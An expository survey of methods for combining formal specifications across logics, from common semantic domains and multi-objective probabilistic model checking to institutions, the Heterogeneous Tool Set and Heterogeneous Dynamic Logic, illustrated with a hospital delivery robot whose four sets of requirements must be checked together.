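Each member of this domain is one complete way the world might be. It consists of individuals, such as events and the intervals between them, and predicates, which are properties of individuals or relations among them. A specification in any language denotes the set of members that satisfy it. Composing several specifications means taking the members that satisfy them all. In predicate logic, this is done by joining the translated formulas with "and". The specifications are consistent if the joined formula is satisfiable, meaning at least one member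 of the domain makes it true.

The nurses' rule is easy to translate. For all intervals v and w and every event e,

alarm(v) ∧ ends(e, v) ∧ begins(e, w) → stopped(w).

In words, if an alarm is sounding in one interval, the robot stands still in the next.

Zave and Jackson give the example of a factory machine with two input belts and one output belt. A flow diagram of the factory implies that every action of the machine takes an item from an input belt or puts one on the output belt. A second diagram, of the machine's timing, implies that every action takes an item from each input belt and puts one on the output belt, all at once. Joined with "and", the two diagrams describe a machine that does all three at once, as an engineer looking at both would expect.

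When the requirements are sets in a common domain, an object satisfies all of them exactly when it belongs to every set. If four tools show that the same object belongs to four such sets, the joint claim follows. Consistency is a much weaker result, because it shows only that some object could satisfy every requirement. The hospital's requirements are consistent, since some robot could deliver every time without touching anyone, but the hospital's own robot still breaks the insurer's limits.

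Zave and Jackson set themselves three criteria for success. Composition should accommodate many different specification styles. It should work wherever people draw the boundaries between languages, even if the descriptions overlap or leave gaps. It should also match the specifiers' intuitions, without making descriptions that make sense together contradictory or properties that affect each other independent.

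The last criterion is hard for strongly typed languages to meet because they assume that basic types have no members in common. If a payroll system has the type "employee" and a tax system has the type "taxpayer", combining the two in a typed language may imply that no employee pays tax. In the common domain, both are ordinary predicates and can be true of the same person. If two companies define "manager" differently, each definition gets its own name and nobody has to rewrite either specification. The hospital could handle its two meanings of "contact" in the same way.

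Giving a language semantics in the common domain may change its meaning slightly. In Z, a specification language based on set theory, two project records with identical contents are equal, but in Zave and Jackson's translation they are two distinct projects. Zave and Jackson argued that the standard semantics of many languages are incompatible, so anyone composing them has to accept some alternative. They expected the benefits to justify such changes, but admitted that it would take much more experience to make the argument convincing. They also left open how easily one could compose specifications with different models of time. The hospital has this problem, because the nurses count time in steps and the safety engineer counts it in seconds.

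### Viewpoints in different notations

In *A Relational Framework for the Integration of Specifications*, Boiten and Derrick (2003) doubted that predicate logic was a good common language. They studied systems that several participants describe from their own viewpoints, as when a borrower and a library manager each describe the loan of a book. If predicate logic is the only common language for two viewpoints, their combination is unlikely to be in terms that either participant understands, and a contradiction appears only as "false". That result would not show the nurses and the insurer which of their requirements clash.

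Boiten and Derrick define consistency through development instead. Each viewpoint comes with a relation that determines which more detailed specifications are acceptable developments of it. With specᵢ for the viewpoints and devᵢ for their relations, the viewpoints are consistent if

there is an s such that (specᵢ, s) ∈ devᵢ for every i.

A single further specification, s, must be acceptable to every party. The hospital already has a candidate for s, the robot's policy in its world model, and each party's verifier tests whether that party can accept it.

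Viewpoints can also differ in their level of detail. A client may see one server where the operator sees a queue of them. Boiten and Derrick therefore recommend documenting the "correspondences" between viewpoints, for instance that "stopped" in the nurses' model means a speed of zero in the engineer's. For contradictory viewpoints, they suggest cutting the specifications down in parallel as long as the contradiction remains, much as a programmer trims a faulty program to isolate the fault.

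Boiten and Derrick's approach still partly depends on a common language. Viewpoints in different notations have to be developed into something shared, such as a programming language, and Boiten and Derrick acknowledge that this could bring back the problems of a common semantics. A consistency check also goes out of date as soon as one party develops its specification further. If the nurses revise their rule, somebody has to repeat the check.

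### Turning formulas into automata

The domain in Zave and Jackson's examples would not suit the insurer. Each member contains exactly one sequence of events, in which a contact either occurs or does not, so it cannot represent a probability of 0.05. It would be better for each member to be a Markov chain that describes the robot's world under one environment strategy. The nurses' rule, the insurer's limits and the finance office's budget are each true or false of such a chain.

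Multi-objective model checking is the standard technique for checking several of these requirements together. Baier, Chau and colleagues (2025) describe three steps in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes*: building a product of the model with automata, finding the sets of states where a run can stay forever, and computing the probabilities of reaching them.

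An automaton here is a small machine that reads a run state by state and stores only what it needs to check one formula. The automaton for the nurses' formula, G (alarm → X stopped), needs three memory states and starts in "calm".

| Memory | What the automaton reads | New memory |
|---|---|---|
| calm | no alarm | calm |
| calm | alarm | waiting |
| waiting | robot stopped, no alarm | calm |
| waiting | robot stopped, alarm | waiting |
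| waiting | robot moving | broken |
| broken | anything | broken |

A run breaks the nurses' rule exactly when the automaton reaches "broken". Each of the insurer's two limits needs its own automaton with two memory states. One automaton records whether there has been a contact, and the other records whether there has been a delivery.

A state of the product consists of a state of the world model and the current memory of every automaton. The three automata have 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations of memories, so a world model with 1,000 states gives a product with at most 12,000 states. The automata don't affect the world model's behavior, so the probabilities stay the same. The product's state records whether a contact occurred on the way to a delivery, which the world model's state "delivered" may not. This matters under strategy A, where a robot that touches someone still goes on to deliver.

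The second step looks for end components, sets of states where the environment can keep a run forever. Every run ends up in one with probability 1. The robot has two simple kinds, "delivered" and "stuck", and it is obvious which requirements a run meets once it is there. Requirements about endless repetition are harder. Suppose one party wants the robot to keep returning to the charger forever, and another wants it to eventually leave the charger for good. A robot that can drive in a loop past the charger could satisfy either party with probability 1, but no single run satisfies both. Baier and colleagues give an abstract example with this structure. The algorithm therefore checks every combination of requirements in each maximal end component, which means 16 combinations for four requirements.

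### Several bounds in one linear programme

The third step is linear programming, a standard method for deciding whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution. The unknowns are the expected numbers of times the environment makes each choice in each state. For every state, the expected number of departures minus the expected number of arrivals must equal the probability of starting there. A stuck robot would visit "stuck" infinitely often, so the algorithm first replaces each end component with a single state and an exit.

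The robot's environment makes only one choice, at the start. With x for the expected number of times it chooses A and y for B, the inequalities are

- x + y = 1, because the environment chooses once,
- x + 0.9y ≥ 0.99 for delivery,
- 0.05x ≤ 0.01 for contact, and
- 10x + 10y ≤ 12 for energy.

The nurses' rule adds the constraint that the probability of reaching "broken" must be 0. These inequalities have no solution, for the same reason that no mixture of A and B meets both of the insurer's limits. If there were a solution, its values of x and y would also define the environment strategy that meets all the bounds.

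The budget enters through the energy used after each choice, which is 10 in both cases, and needs no extra states. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2013), in *Compositional probabilistic verification through multi-objective model checking*, explain how to express "until delivery" by changing the model so that it adds no more cost after the target, which at worst doubles the number of states. For stuck runs, this is equivalent to using the accumulated rule, whereas PRISM's own operator uses the infinite one. This is the kind of shift in meaning that Zave and Jackson conceded, and under B it changes the verdict from "over budget" to "within budget".

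A limit on individual trips would need a counter. If the finance office required that a trip use at most 12 units of energy with probability 0.99, the product would have to track the energy the robot had used so far. With whole units, the counter has 14 values, from 0 to 12 and "over", so the product could become 14 times as large.

The linear programme determines whether some environment strategy meets all the bounds, but the hospital wants to know whether every strategy does. Kwiatkowska and colleagues observe that, for that question, a conjunction of k requirements splits into k separate checks. The joint calculation therefore adds nothing to separate checks on the same model. The benefit of the translation is to ensure that the checks all use the same model.

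The joint calculation is necessary when a requirement depends on an assumption about probabilities. Suppose the ward manager promises that staff will be walking through the corridor on at least 95% of trips, which means the environment follows A with probability at least 0.95. The analyst asks whether any strategy keeps this promise and still has a delivery probability below 0.99. None does, because the delivery probability is then at least 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.995. The promise therefore guarantees the delivery limit, but it also rules out the contact limit, because the contact probability is at least 0.0475. Neither the promise nor the delivery limit holds for every strategy, so checking them separately wouldn't show that one implies the other. Kwiatkowska and colleagues use queries of this form as the basis of a method for verifying large systems in parts. They added the method to PRISM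 and verified some models that were too large for conventional checking.

### The distance requirement

The safety engineer's requirement, that the distance stay above 0.5 metres for 60 seconds, does not directly fit this construction because the automata read a run one state at a time. Time alone is often manageable because the "digital clocks" approach, which Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention, turns many real-time probabilistic models into ordinary ones by treating the passing of a time unit as a special action. But the distance varies continuously between those units.

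To bring the requirement into the product, the analyst has to sample the distance and add a safety margin. Suppose the robot and a person can approach each other at up to 2 metres per second and the model records the distance once a second. Between two readings of 1.5 metres, they could approach for half a second, come within 0.5 metres and move apart again, so every reading must be above 1.5 metres. With ten readings a second, the distance can fall by at most 0.1 metres between equal readings, so readings above 0.6 metres are enough. A robot that never comes closer than 0.8 metres may fail the first check but passes the second. However, the second check has to follow the robot for 600 steps instead of 60. At either sampling rate, a pass implies that the original requirement holds, but a failure may be due only to the margin.

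A richer common model can avoid sampling. Hartmanns and Hermanns (2014) describe the Modest Toolset, which builds several input languages and analysis tools on networks of stochastic hybrid automata. These automata combine open choices, probabilities and continuous motion, so the engineer and the insurer could both use them to describe their robot. But requirements stated in such a model can be hard to check, because no algorithm can decide for every hybrid automaton whether it reaches a given state. The 2019 tool comparison organised by Hahn and colleagues included only model types that at least two participating tools supported, which excluded stochastic hybrid automata.

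### What the translation costs

The automata in the product have to be deterministic, meaning that their state depends only on what they have read so far. Otherwise, the computed probability can be too low. For example, the formula "at the next step the door is open, or at the next step it is shut" is always true, but a nondeterministic automaton may guess in advance which half will come true. If the door opens with probability 0.5, either guess is right with probability 0.5, so the product would give a highest probability of 0.5 instead of 1.

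*Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* (2013) explains that translating an LTL formula into a nondeterministic automaton can cause an exponential increase in size. Making that automaton deterministic can cause a second exponential increase, so the worst case is doubly exponential. A quantity that grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ is 16 for n = 2, 65,536 for n = 4 and more than four billion for n = 5.

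Better translations help only up to a point. Some methods use automata that are deterministic only from a certain stage of the run onwards. According to *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (2017), even these can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and there is a matching lower bound. An obvious way of making them fully deterministic would add a third exponential, but the paper's construction avoids this. *Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* reports that checking PCTL is tractable, while checking probabilistic LTL on a Markov decision process is complete for doubly exponential time, so every algorithm for it must take that long on some inputs. An insurer whose limits fit in PCTL therefore loses a fast check if the hospital insists on using the general method for everything.

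Supporters of the translation can answer that these figures describe long and awkward formulas, whereas the nurses' automaton has only three states. Etessami and colleagues point out that the model is typically far larger than the query, and only the query causes the doubly exponential growth. They also show that the worst-case bound for several LTL requirements is the same as for one. Still, each new requirement multiplies the size of the product, and PRISM's earlier trouble with three fairness requirements shows that even short formulas can cause practical problems when combined.

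Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012), in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, note that linear programming limits the size of the systems that multi-objective methods can handle. The main alternative is value iteration, which repeatedly improves an estimate of each state's value. Its worst-case time is exponential in the size of the model, but Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that it tends to perform better than linear programming in practice.

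In return, the hospital gets one piece of evidence for the whole query. Baier and colleagues produce certificates that others can check without relying on the tool that found them. For a positive answer, a central part of the certificate is the list of expected counts, which anyone can insert into the inequalities to check that they hold. A certificate grows in proportion to the size of the model but can grow exponentially with the number of requirements.

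### PCTL* and shared file formats

The nurses and the insurer can also put their requirements into one logic without mentioning automata. PCTL* extends PCTL by accepting any LTL formula inside the probability operator. The two parties' requirements become

P≥1 (G (alarm → X stopped)) ∧ P≤0.01 (F contact) ∧ P≥0.99 (F delivered).

Because the nurses' rule is a safety property, writing it with P≥1 loses nothing.

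PCTL* also contains formulas that neither of the smaller logics can express, because the LTL part may itself contain probability operators. An example is

P≥0.99 (F delivered ∧ G P≥0.9 (F charging)).

This formula requires that, with probability at least 0.99, the robot delivers and is never in a state from which its chance of getting back to a charger is below 0.9. A tool can check such a formula by finding the states where the inner bound holds, giving them a new label, and then treating the rest as an ordinary LTL formula. Energy budgets are not part of PCTL*, but Hahn and colleagues note that PRISM's property language includes all of PCTL* and adds rewards.

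Sharing a file format is a more modest form of unification. *JANI*, by Budde, Dehnert and colleagues, proposed the format that Hahn and colleagues later used in their comparison. A JANI file describes a model as a network of communicating automata, and the format supports twelve kinds of model, from simple transition systems to stochastic hybrid automata. With a shared file, the insurer's and the finance office's tools would read the same labels and parameters, which removes one source of false joint claims. In 2019, however, some of the nine tools in the comparison could not read JANI and had to work from the models' original languages.

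The Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set lists tools that translate other modelling languages into JANI and back. CONVINCE's *Quick Start* describes a converter that takes components written for ROS, a widely used robot software, and produces a JANI model. Its example is a battery that loses 1% of its charge per second. The user has to set a maximum running time, which the guide says must be at least 100 seconds for the property to make sense. With a limit of 50 seconds, "the battery never runs flat" would be true of the model however badly the robot managed its energy. Even an automatic translation can therefore add an assumption that was not in the original requirement.

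MoXI has a similar purpose for model checkers that work without probabilities, such as those for hardware designs. It builds on SMT-LIB, the standard input language for automatic solvers of logical constraints. A hospital could send the nurses' rule through MoXI and the insurer's limits through JANI, but it would have two common languages and still have to show that the two files describe the same robot.

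Why3, a platform for verifying programs, separates the language of the requirements from the choice of tool more cleanly. The user writes a program and its specification in one language. Why3 works out which logical statements must be true for the program to meet the specification, then translates each one and sends it to a suitable prover. One prover may be good at arithmetic and another at reasoning about data structures. Their results can be combined because every statement comes from the same specification under the same semantics, provided that the translations and provers are sound. Why3 has no built-in treatment of probability, so the insurer's limits would need a good deal of extra mathematics first.

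### ARIA's common substrate

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has the most ambitious current plan of this kind. Ammann argues that real systems mix digital control with continuous motion, and predictable computation with random surroundings. Many modelling languages cover parts of this mixture, but building the programme's tools around any one of them would limit how the tools could later be used. The programme therefore plans a "meta-ontology", a common substrate in which people can express, combine and refine the specialised languages.

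The substrate should cover finite and infinite state spaces, continuous quantities such as distance, and deterministic, random and open-ended behaviour. It should also represent both uncertainty that people can describe with probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, which they cannot. The hospital's model needs both because it assigns a probability to a contact under strategy A but no probability to A itself.

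Ammann is betting that category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the maps between them and how those maps combine, makes this possible. Circuits, automata and many other models can be drawn as diagrams of objects joined according to rules, and Ammann thinks this shared structure could let one substrate contain them all. The planned result is a reference definition with formal semantics, operators for composing models and a library of results about when composition works. Ammann compares the most ambitious version of this aim to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model of data, which became the basis for the database language SQL and the many products built on it.

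The comparison also suggests a difficulty, because Codd's model succeeded partly by being restrictive. It kept data in tables and allowed a small set of operations that computers could carry out reliably. ARIA wants much greater expressive power, and for many of the systems on its list no general algorithm can decide whether a requirement holds. The programme has fully funded the work on tools and is due to end in late 2027. As of May 2026 the substrate was still a goal, so the hospital could not use it to combine its four verdicts.

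### Is one language manageable?

Critics object that a logic rich enough to express every requirement becomes unmanageable, and Zave and Jackson agree with much of this. They call it "obviously infeasible" to check a realistic specification after translating all of it into predicate logic, because the formulas are large and incomprehensible and would be too much for the tools of their day to handle.

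They reply that nobody needs to work in the common language every day. It should be used to study which combinations of languages fit together and what can go wrong between them. Practical checks can then be done in the original notations. Their example is the specification of a telephone switching system, written partly in Z and partly in other languages. The parts could contradict each other in only a few ways. One was that a single event, such as pressing a button, might count as two different Z operations. They identified two simple conditions that together rule this out. One is visible in the diagram that connects the parts, and an algorithm can check the other.

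The hospital can divide the work in the same way. Someone proves once, in the common semantics, that verdicts can be combined if they cover every environment strategy of the same model. The nurses can then keep their LTL checker and the insurer its PCTL tool, and nobody has to build one enormous formula for each new robot. The common language therefore requires work for each combination of logics, not for each system. This seems to me the best argument for a common formalism, and it is also why the doubly exponential worst case is less damaging than it first appears.

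 A common semantics can be very hard to compute with and still be a sound place to prove that results fit together.

Readability remains a problem, because people have to understand why a combination fails. Baier and colleagues offer some help with a method for extracting a small part of the model that is enough by itself to demonstrate an answer. For the broken delivery limit, that part could be as small as the start, the bed in the corridor and the robot stuck behind it, which a nurse could follow without reading any formula. Ammann expects AI agents to be the heaviest users of the new substrate, so most of the formal material would not have to suit human readers. People would still have to understand and audit the specifications and assumptions.

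If the nurses' checker and the insurer's tool keep their own semantics, this division of labour works only if somebody proves that each tool's "yes" implies the corresponding statement in the common language. For the finance office, that proof would fail if its tool counted a stuck run as 10 units and the common language counted it as infinity.

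## Keeping several logics and linking them by proved translations

Under the single-language plan, somebody has to prove for each tool that a positive result from it implies the right statement in the common language. Mossakowski and colleagues would keep such proofs but drop the common language. They think a combination of all the logics in use would be unmanageable and possibly inconsistent. In their approach, each party keeps its own logic, and the translations between logics are mathematical objects that people can define, chain together and prove correct.

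### What counts as a logic

Proving anything about translations between arbitrary logics requires a definition of "logic" that covers them all. The computer scientists Joseph Goguen and Rod Burstall provided one, which they called an institution. *Heterogeneous Theories and the Heterogeneous Tool Set* (Mossakowski, 2005) describes its four parts, which for the insurer's logic could be the following.

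- A signature lists the available basic terms, such as "contact" and "delivered".
- The sentences are the formulas that people can write with those terms, such as P≤0.01 (F contact).
- The models give the terms a meaning. Here, each model is a Markov chain with a labelling.
- The satisfaction relation, written M ⊨ φ, determines which sentences are true in which models.

An institution also includes maps between signatures. Suppose a contractor's signature has the terms "touch", "approach" and "delivered", and a map σ sends the insurer's "contact" to "touch" and leaves "delivered" alone. Then σ turns the insurer's limit into P≤0.01 (F touch). Sentences therefore travel from the insurer to the contractor, but models travel the other way. Given the contractor's Markov chain M′, one obtains a model for the insurer by keeping the states and probabilities, labelling a state "contact" wherever M′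 has "touch", and dropping "approach". The notation for this model is M′|σ. The definition requires that

M′ ⊨ σ(φ) if and only if M′|σ ⊨ φ.

This is the satisfaction condition, and it means that a change of names does not affect what is true. If the probability of a touch in M′ is 0.005, the translated limit holds in M′ and the original limit holds in M′|σ. The condition guarantees that the renaming is consistent, but it would also hold if σ sent "contact" to "approach", so somebody still has to choose the right name.

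Mossakowski lists first-order, higher-order, modal and temporal logics among those that researchers have shown to be institutions. PCTL over Markov chains also fits the definition, because a term affects a formula's truth only through the states that the term labels.

### Translations between logics

A translation from a logic I to a logic J is called a comorphism. It has three components: Φ translates signatures from I to J, α translates sentences from I to J, and β translates models from J back to I. They have to meet a satisfaction condition of their own. For every sentence φ of I and every model M′ of J over the translated signature,

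M′ ⊨ α(φ) in J if and only if β(M′) ⊨ φ in I.

Mossakowski's example translates equational logic, in which every sentence is an equation, into first-order logic. Every equation is already a first-order formula, so the translation leaves it unchanged.

Linking the nurses' logic to the insurer's takes more thought because the models of the nurses' LTL are transition systems, which show the possible steps without their probabilities. Let the target be PCTL* over Markov chains, let α translate φ into P≥1 (φ), and let β delete the probabilities from a Markov chain, keeping only the steps with probability above 0. The satisfaction condition then holds for safety formulas such as the nurses' rule, because a safety formula holds on every run exactly when it holds with probability 1.

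The condition fails for "F open", because a door that opens with probability 1 can still have a run on which it stays shut. So α and β form a comorphism from the safety part of LTL but not from all of LTL. Anyone who tried to prove the link for all of LTL would discover the difference between holding on every run and holding with probability 1 before using either tool.

Comorphisms also let the hospital state its joint claim exactly. Suppose all four parties' logics have comorphisms into one richer logic, with model translations β₁ to β₄. The joint claim is then that a single model W describes the robot, that β₁(W) satisfies the nurses' formula, that β₂(W) satisfies the insurer's, and so on. If each tool has checked its formula on the corresponding βᵢ(W), the satisfaction conditions turn the four verdicts into facts about W. The hospital still has to show that the models its tools checked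 all come from the same W.

### Borrowing a prover

Many logics have no good prover. Their users can translate a problem into a logic that has one, run the prover there and apply the answer to the original problem. *Heterogeneous Development Graphs and Heterogeneous Borrowing* (Mossakowski, 2002) gives conditions under which this "borrowing" works.

A prover shows that a conclusion φ follows from a set of assumptions Γ, meaning that φ is true in every model that satisfies Γ. Besides the satisfaction condition, borrowing requires model expansion, which means that every source model M equals β(M′) for some target model M′. Suppose the target logic's prover has derived α(φ) from the translated assumptions α(Γ), and let M be any source model that satisfies Γ. Model expansion gives a target model M′ with β(M′) = M. By the satisfaction condition, M′ satisfies α(Γ), so it also satisfies α(φ), and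 therefore M satisfies φ.

1. By model expansion, there is an M′ with β(M′) = M.
2. By the satisfaction condition, M′ satisfies the translated assumptions.
3. The prover's result then implies that M′ satisfies α(φ).
4. By the satisfaction condition again, M satisfies φ.

If M has no counterpart M′, the argument cannot start, and M may be a counterexample that the proof does not cover.

For example, the hospital's monitoring team uses a temporal logic whose models include both infinite runs and recordings that end. It wants to borrow a prover for standard LTL, whose models are all infinite. The team leaves its formulas unchanged, and β maps each infinite run to itself. The satisfaction condition holds because each formula has the same truth value in both logics on any infinite run, but β maps no LTL model to a recording that ends. The prover correctly derives G X true, which means that every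 step has a next step, but this is false of every recording that ends.

The error could affect the nurses. The LTL prover can derive "every alarm is followed by a step at which the robot stands still" from "no alarm is followed by a step at which the robot moves". A recording that ends on an alarm satisfies the assumption but violates the conclusion under strong next, which requires a next step to exist.

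A better translation fixes the problem by adding a term "ended" and representing each recording as an infinite run in which "ended" is false through the last recorded step and true forever after. Mossakowski's definition allows a translation to add axioms, so this one can require that "ended" is false at the start and stays true once it becomes true. "X φ" becomes X (¬ended ∧ φ), and "G φ" becomes G (ended ∨ φ), with φ translated in the same way. Every recording now has a counterpart, and G X true becomes G (ended ∨ X ¬ended), which the prover cannot derive.

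Checking one model requires less than proving something about all of them. To check the nurses' rule on the robot with the insurer's tool, the hospital needs only one Markov chain that β translates into the nurses' transition system. It can build one by giving equal probabilities to the steps out of each state.

### The Heterogeneous Tool Set

Mossakowski and colleagues implemented this theory in the Heterogeneous Tool Set (Hets). Its core is a graph with logics as nodes and comorphisms as arrows. In 2007 it offered ten logics, including propositional logic, several extensions of first-order logic, a web ontology language and the programming language Haskell. Only three came with provers, so users of the others had to borrow a prover by translating their problems into a logic that had one. By default, Hets translates a problem along the shortest path to the user's chosen prover, but users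 can choose a different path.

Hets would treat the differing versions of "and" in Isabelle/HOL and PVS as separate symbols, and a comorphism would have to define how they relate. The design allows this, but Mossakowski and colleagues had not yet added PVS.

Hets organises a project as a development graph in which each node is a specification in one of the logics. A definition link imports the axioms of one node into another, while a theorem link represents the claim that all the axioms of one node hold in another. Both kinds can connect nodes in different logics. The software breaks theorem links into smaller goals at individual nodes, sends each goal to a suitable prover, and turns a node from red to green once its goals are proved. A hospital whose logics were all in Hets could draw a theorem link from each party's requirement to its description of the robot. Proving all the links would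 establish the joint claim for every model that fits the description.

When a theorem link connects two logics, Hets can search for any logic that has good tools and that both can be translated into, whereas Zave and Jackson's approach uses one fixed common domain.

The main worked example concerns RCC8, a calculus for reasoning about regions of space. It has eight basic relations between two regions, such as "disconnected", "partially overlapping" and "equal". A composition table lists what follows from a pair of relations. For instance, if the robot is inside its safety zone and the zone is disconnected from a patient, the robot is disconnected from the patient. Mossakowski and colleagues had found errors in published tables, so they set out to verify the RCC8 table for regions in a metric space, where the distance between any two points is defined.

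The proof is split between two provers. Four "bridge lemmas" show that closed discs in a metric space obey certain axioms about connectedness. These lemmas need higher-order logic, and a person proved them with the interactive prover Isabelle. Another 95 theorems derive the table from those same axioms. They need only first-order logic, so the automatic prover SPASS could prove them. Translating everything into higher-order logic would also have worked, but a person would have had to guide many more proofs.

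None of the ten logics deals with probability, real time or rewards. The closest match for the hospital is a temporal logic that Mossakowski and colleagues used, within a modal extension of first-order logic, to state that a buffer cannot keep reading forever without writing. The insurer's PCTL would need a new node and at least one new comorphism. The survey *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) reports that developers of probabilistic tools instead added costs, rewards and clocks by extending their own models, logics and algorithms.

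### Combining model checkers

Hets keeps logics separate, so users cannot mix operators from different logics in one formula. Franceschet, Montanari and de Rijke allow this in *Model checking for combined logics with an application to mobile systems* and build a checker for the mixed formulas from existing checkers. They study three kinds of combination.

Temporalization puts one logic inside another. The outer logic describes how things change over time, and each point in time has a complete model of the inner logic attached to it. Suppose each day in the hospital's calendar has its own Markov chain for that day's trips. The insurer could then require that the robot be out of service on the day after any day that breaks the contact limit:

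G (¬P≤0.01 (F contact) → X out-of-service).

The combined checker first runs the PCTL tool on each day's chain and marks the days on which P≤0.01 (F contact) is true. It then replaces this part of the formula with the mark and gives the result to the temporal checker, which does not need to handle probabilities.

An independent combination lets operators from both logics appear inside each other to any depth. The checker works from the smallest parts of the formula to the largest. For each part, it calls the tool for the outermost operator and labels the states where that part is true. Later stages treat these labels as basic terms.

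In a join, each state is a pair, such as a time and a place, and each logic describes movement along one of the two dimensions. Moving to the next time and then to the next place leads to the same state as taking those steps in the opposite order. In an independent combination, the two orders can lead to different states.

Franceschet and colleagues prove that, for finite models, all three combined checkers always terminate and give correct answers if the component checkers do. This condition excludes some useful tools, such as one that never wrongly reports that the contact limit is met but often fails to confirm it when it is. If the combined checker treats "not confirmed" as "false", it treats the negation of the limit as true, so it may report that "on some day the contact limit fails" is true when the limit holds every day.

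Combining logics adds little computation. For two copies of CTL, a non-probabilistic relative of PCTL, the time to check an independent combination grows in proportion to the size of the model and the length of the formula. Franceschet and colleagues checked a grid of about a million states in two minutes on a 300 MHz workstation. In another test, with the grid and formula length held fixed, the check took 1.9 seconds when the formula stayed within one logic and 5.6 seconds when it switched logics 19 times.

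Provers are much harder to combine. Franceschet and colleagues cite a result that no procedure can list all the valid formulas of the join of two linear temporal logics, so no proof system can derive them all. The hospital can avoid this problem if it only needs to check finite models of one robot.

The method assumes that the system already divides into suitable parts, and the parts can interact only loosely. In a temporalized logic, once the evaluation of a formula moves into an inner model, it cannot return to the outer timeline, so a formula cannot track a trolley from one snapshot of the ward to the next. For the same reason, the temporalized framework of Franceschet and colleagues cannot express that everything that enters a certain place stays there.

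Konur, Fisher and Schewe (2013), in *Combined model checking for temporal, probabilistic, and real-time logics*, extend combined checking to two kinds of logic that Hets lacked in 2007. They do this because realistic multi-agent systems involve probability and real time as well as knowledge, beliefs and goals.

### Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic

The methods so far combine formulas. *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Ulbrich and colleagues, 2026) also combines programs, which makes it possible to reason about a controller and a physical machine that repeatedly affect each other.

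Dynamic logic is a family of logics for reasoning about programs. The formula [p] F means that F holds after every execution of the program p, and ⟨p⟩ F means that it holds after at least one. For example,

0 ≤ v → [w := v + 1] 1 ≤ w

states that if the integer v is not negative, then w is at least 1 after the program sets it to v + 1. Versions of dynamic logic exist for Java and for physical motion, among others, but each covers only one language.

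Teuber and colleagues based Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic on SMT solvers, programs that decide whether a formula about integers, arrays and other data can be true. An SMT solver passes each part of the formula to a procedure specialised for that type of data, and it can combine the answers because every procedure meets the same general conditions. Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic combines reasoning about different programming languages in a similar way.

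Its counterpart to a specialised procedure is a dynamic theory, which consists of variables, basic formulas and programs, with a semantics for each. The semantics must allow the value of one variable to change without changing the others. Each basic formula and each program may depend on only finitely many variables, and a program's behaviour may depend only on the values of the variables. These conditions are enough to prove rules that hold in every dynamic theory. For example, if a formula is true before a program runs, and the program changes none of the variables in the formula, the formula is still true afterwards.

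Lifting adds constructs to a dynamic theory. One lifting adds the command v := *, which gives v an arbitrary value, and another adds sequences, choices, tests and loops. The result is again a dynamic theory, and earlier proofs remain valid in it.

Combination joins two theories. Each state of the combined theory is a pair with one state from each, and the two halves are initially unrelated. The user connects them by adding basic formulas that mention variables from both theories, such as "this Java integer is that real number, rounded". To pass a value from one theory to the other, a program gives the receiving variable an arbitrary value and then tests whether it has the required relation to the original. Lifting the combined theory then produces loops that contain programs from both languages.

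This goes beyond an older method called fibring, which merges the formulas of two logics but not their programs. With fibring, one can state what is true after the controller has run once and the car has then moved once, but not what is true after an arbitrary number of such rounds.

Teuber and colleagues proved in the proof assistant Isabelle that all their rules are sound. They also proved relative completeness. A theory is relatively complete if every valid formula can be proved when all true statements about the underlying data may be assumed. If two theories are relatively complete and meet some further conditions, their combination is relatively complete too. One condition is that the theories can exchange integers, which they need to keep a common count of how often a loop has run.

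### A Java controller and a car

In the case study, a car approaches a stop sign. A Java method reads the car's speed and its distance from the sign, then chooses an acceleration. Differential equations describe how the car then moves for up to T seconds, after which the method runs again.

Neither logic alone is enough to prove safety. Java dynamic logic covers integer overflow and computer memory but not differential equations. Differential dynamic logic covers the motion those equations describe, but all its variables are real numbers.

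1. With KeY, a prover for Java, Teuber and colleagues showed that the method always chooses an acceleration within the permitted range and brakes fully when a certain condition holds.
2. With KeYmaera X, a prover for physical motion, they considered a car that can still stop before the sign and whose acceleration follows suitable rules. They showed that it can still stop before the sign after moving for up to T seconds.
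3. With the combined rules, they showed that the Java method's choices satisfy the rules assumed in the second part. One full round therefore keeps the car able to stop, and by induction so does any number of rounds.

If the car braked fully from now on, it would stop at x + v²/(2B), where x is its position, v its speed and B its maximum braking deceleration. For example, a car that travels at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs another 10 metres to stop. If the stop sign is at position s, the proof has to show that x + v²/(2B) ≤ s after every round.

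The link between the two halves needs as much care as the halves themselves. The Java method uses whole numbers in hundredths of the physical units, so its readings may be off by half a hundredth. To allow for this error, its braking condition assumes a speed one hundredth higher and a distance one hundredth shorter than the readings. Separate verdicts on the exact motion and the integer program would not have shown that the rounding was harmless.

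KeY and KeYmaera X checked the proofs about the two components, but no tool yet carries out the combined proof from start to finish. Teuber and colleagues report that such proofs soon become too large to do by hand, and they plan to develop their Isabelle work into a practical tool.

For the hospital, the case suggests how to join a proof about the robot's software to one about its movement. It does not help the insurer. Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic combines program logics and defines a program's meaning as a set of pairs of states, one before the program runs and one after. A pair can show that a contact is possible but not that its probability is 0.05. Expected energy is an average over probabilities, so the paper does not cover it either.

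The safety engineer's requirement is closer. Differential dynamic logic describes the state at the end of a program, while the engineer cares about a whole minute. Ahmad and Jeannin (2021), in *A Program Logic to Verify Signal Temporal Logic Specifications of Hybrid Systems*, add part of STL to differential dynamic logic. STL by itself evaluates one run at a time, but in their logic the engineer can write

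[robot] G[0,60] (d > 0.5),

which states that the distance stays above half a metre for 60 seconds on every execution of the robot's program. They prove that their rules are sound and relatively complete.

### Unifying Theories of Programming

Tony Hoare and He Jifeng took a different approach to combining languages in the 1990s. Their Unifying Theories of Programming gives many programming languages a common semantics with a shared state. Researchers have formalised it in Isabelle and can use it to prove properties of systems written in several languages.

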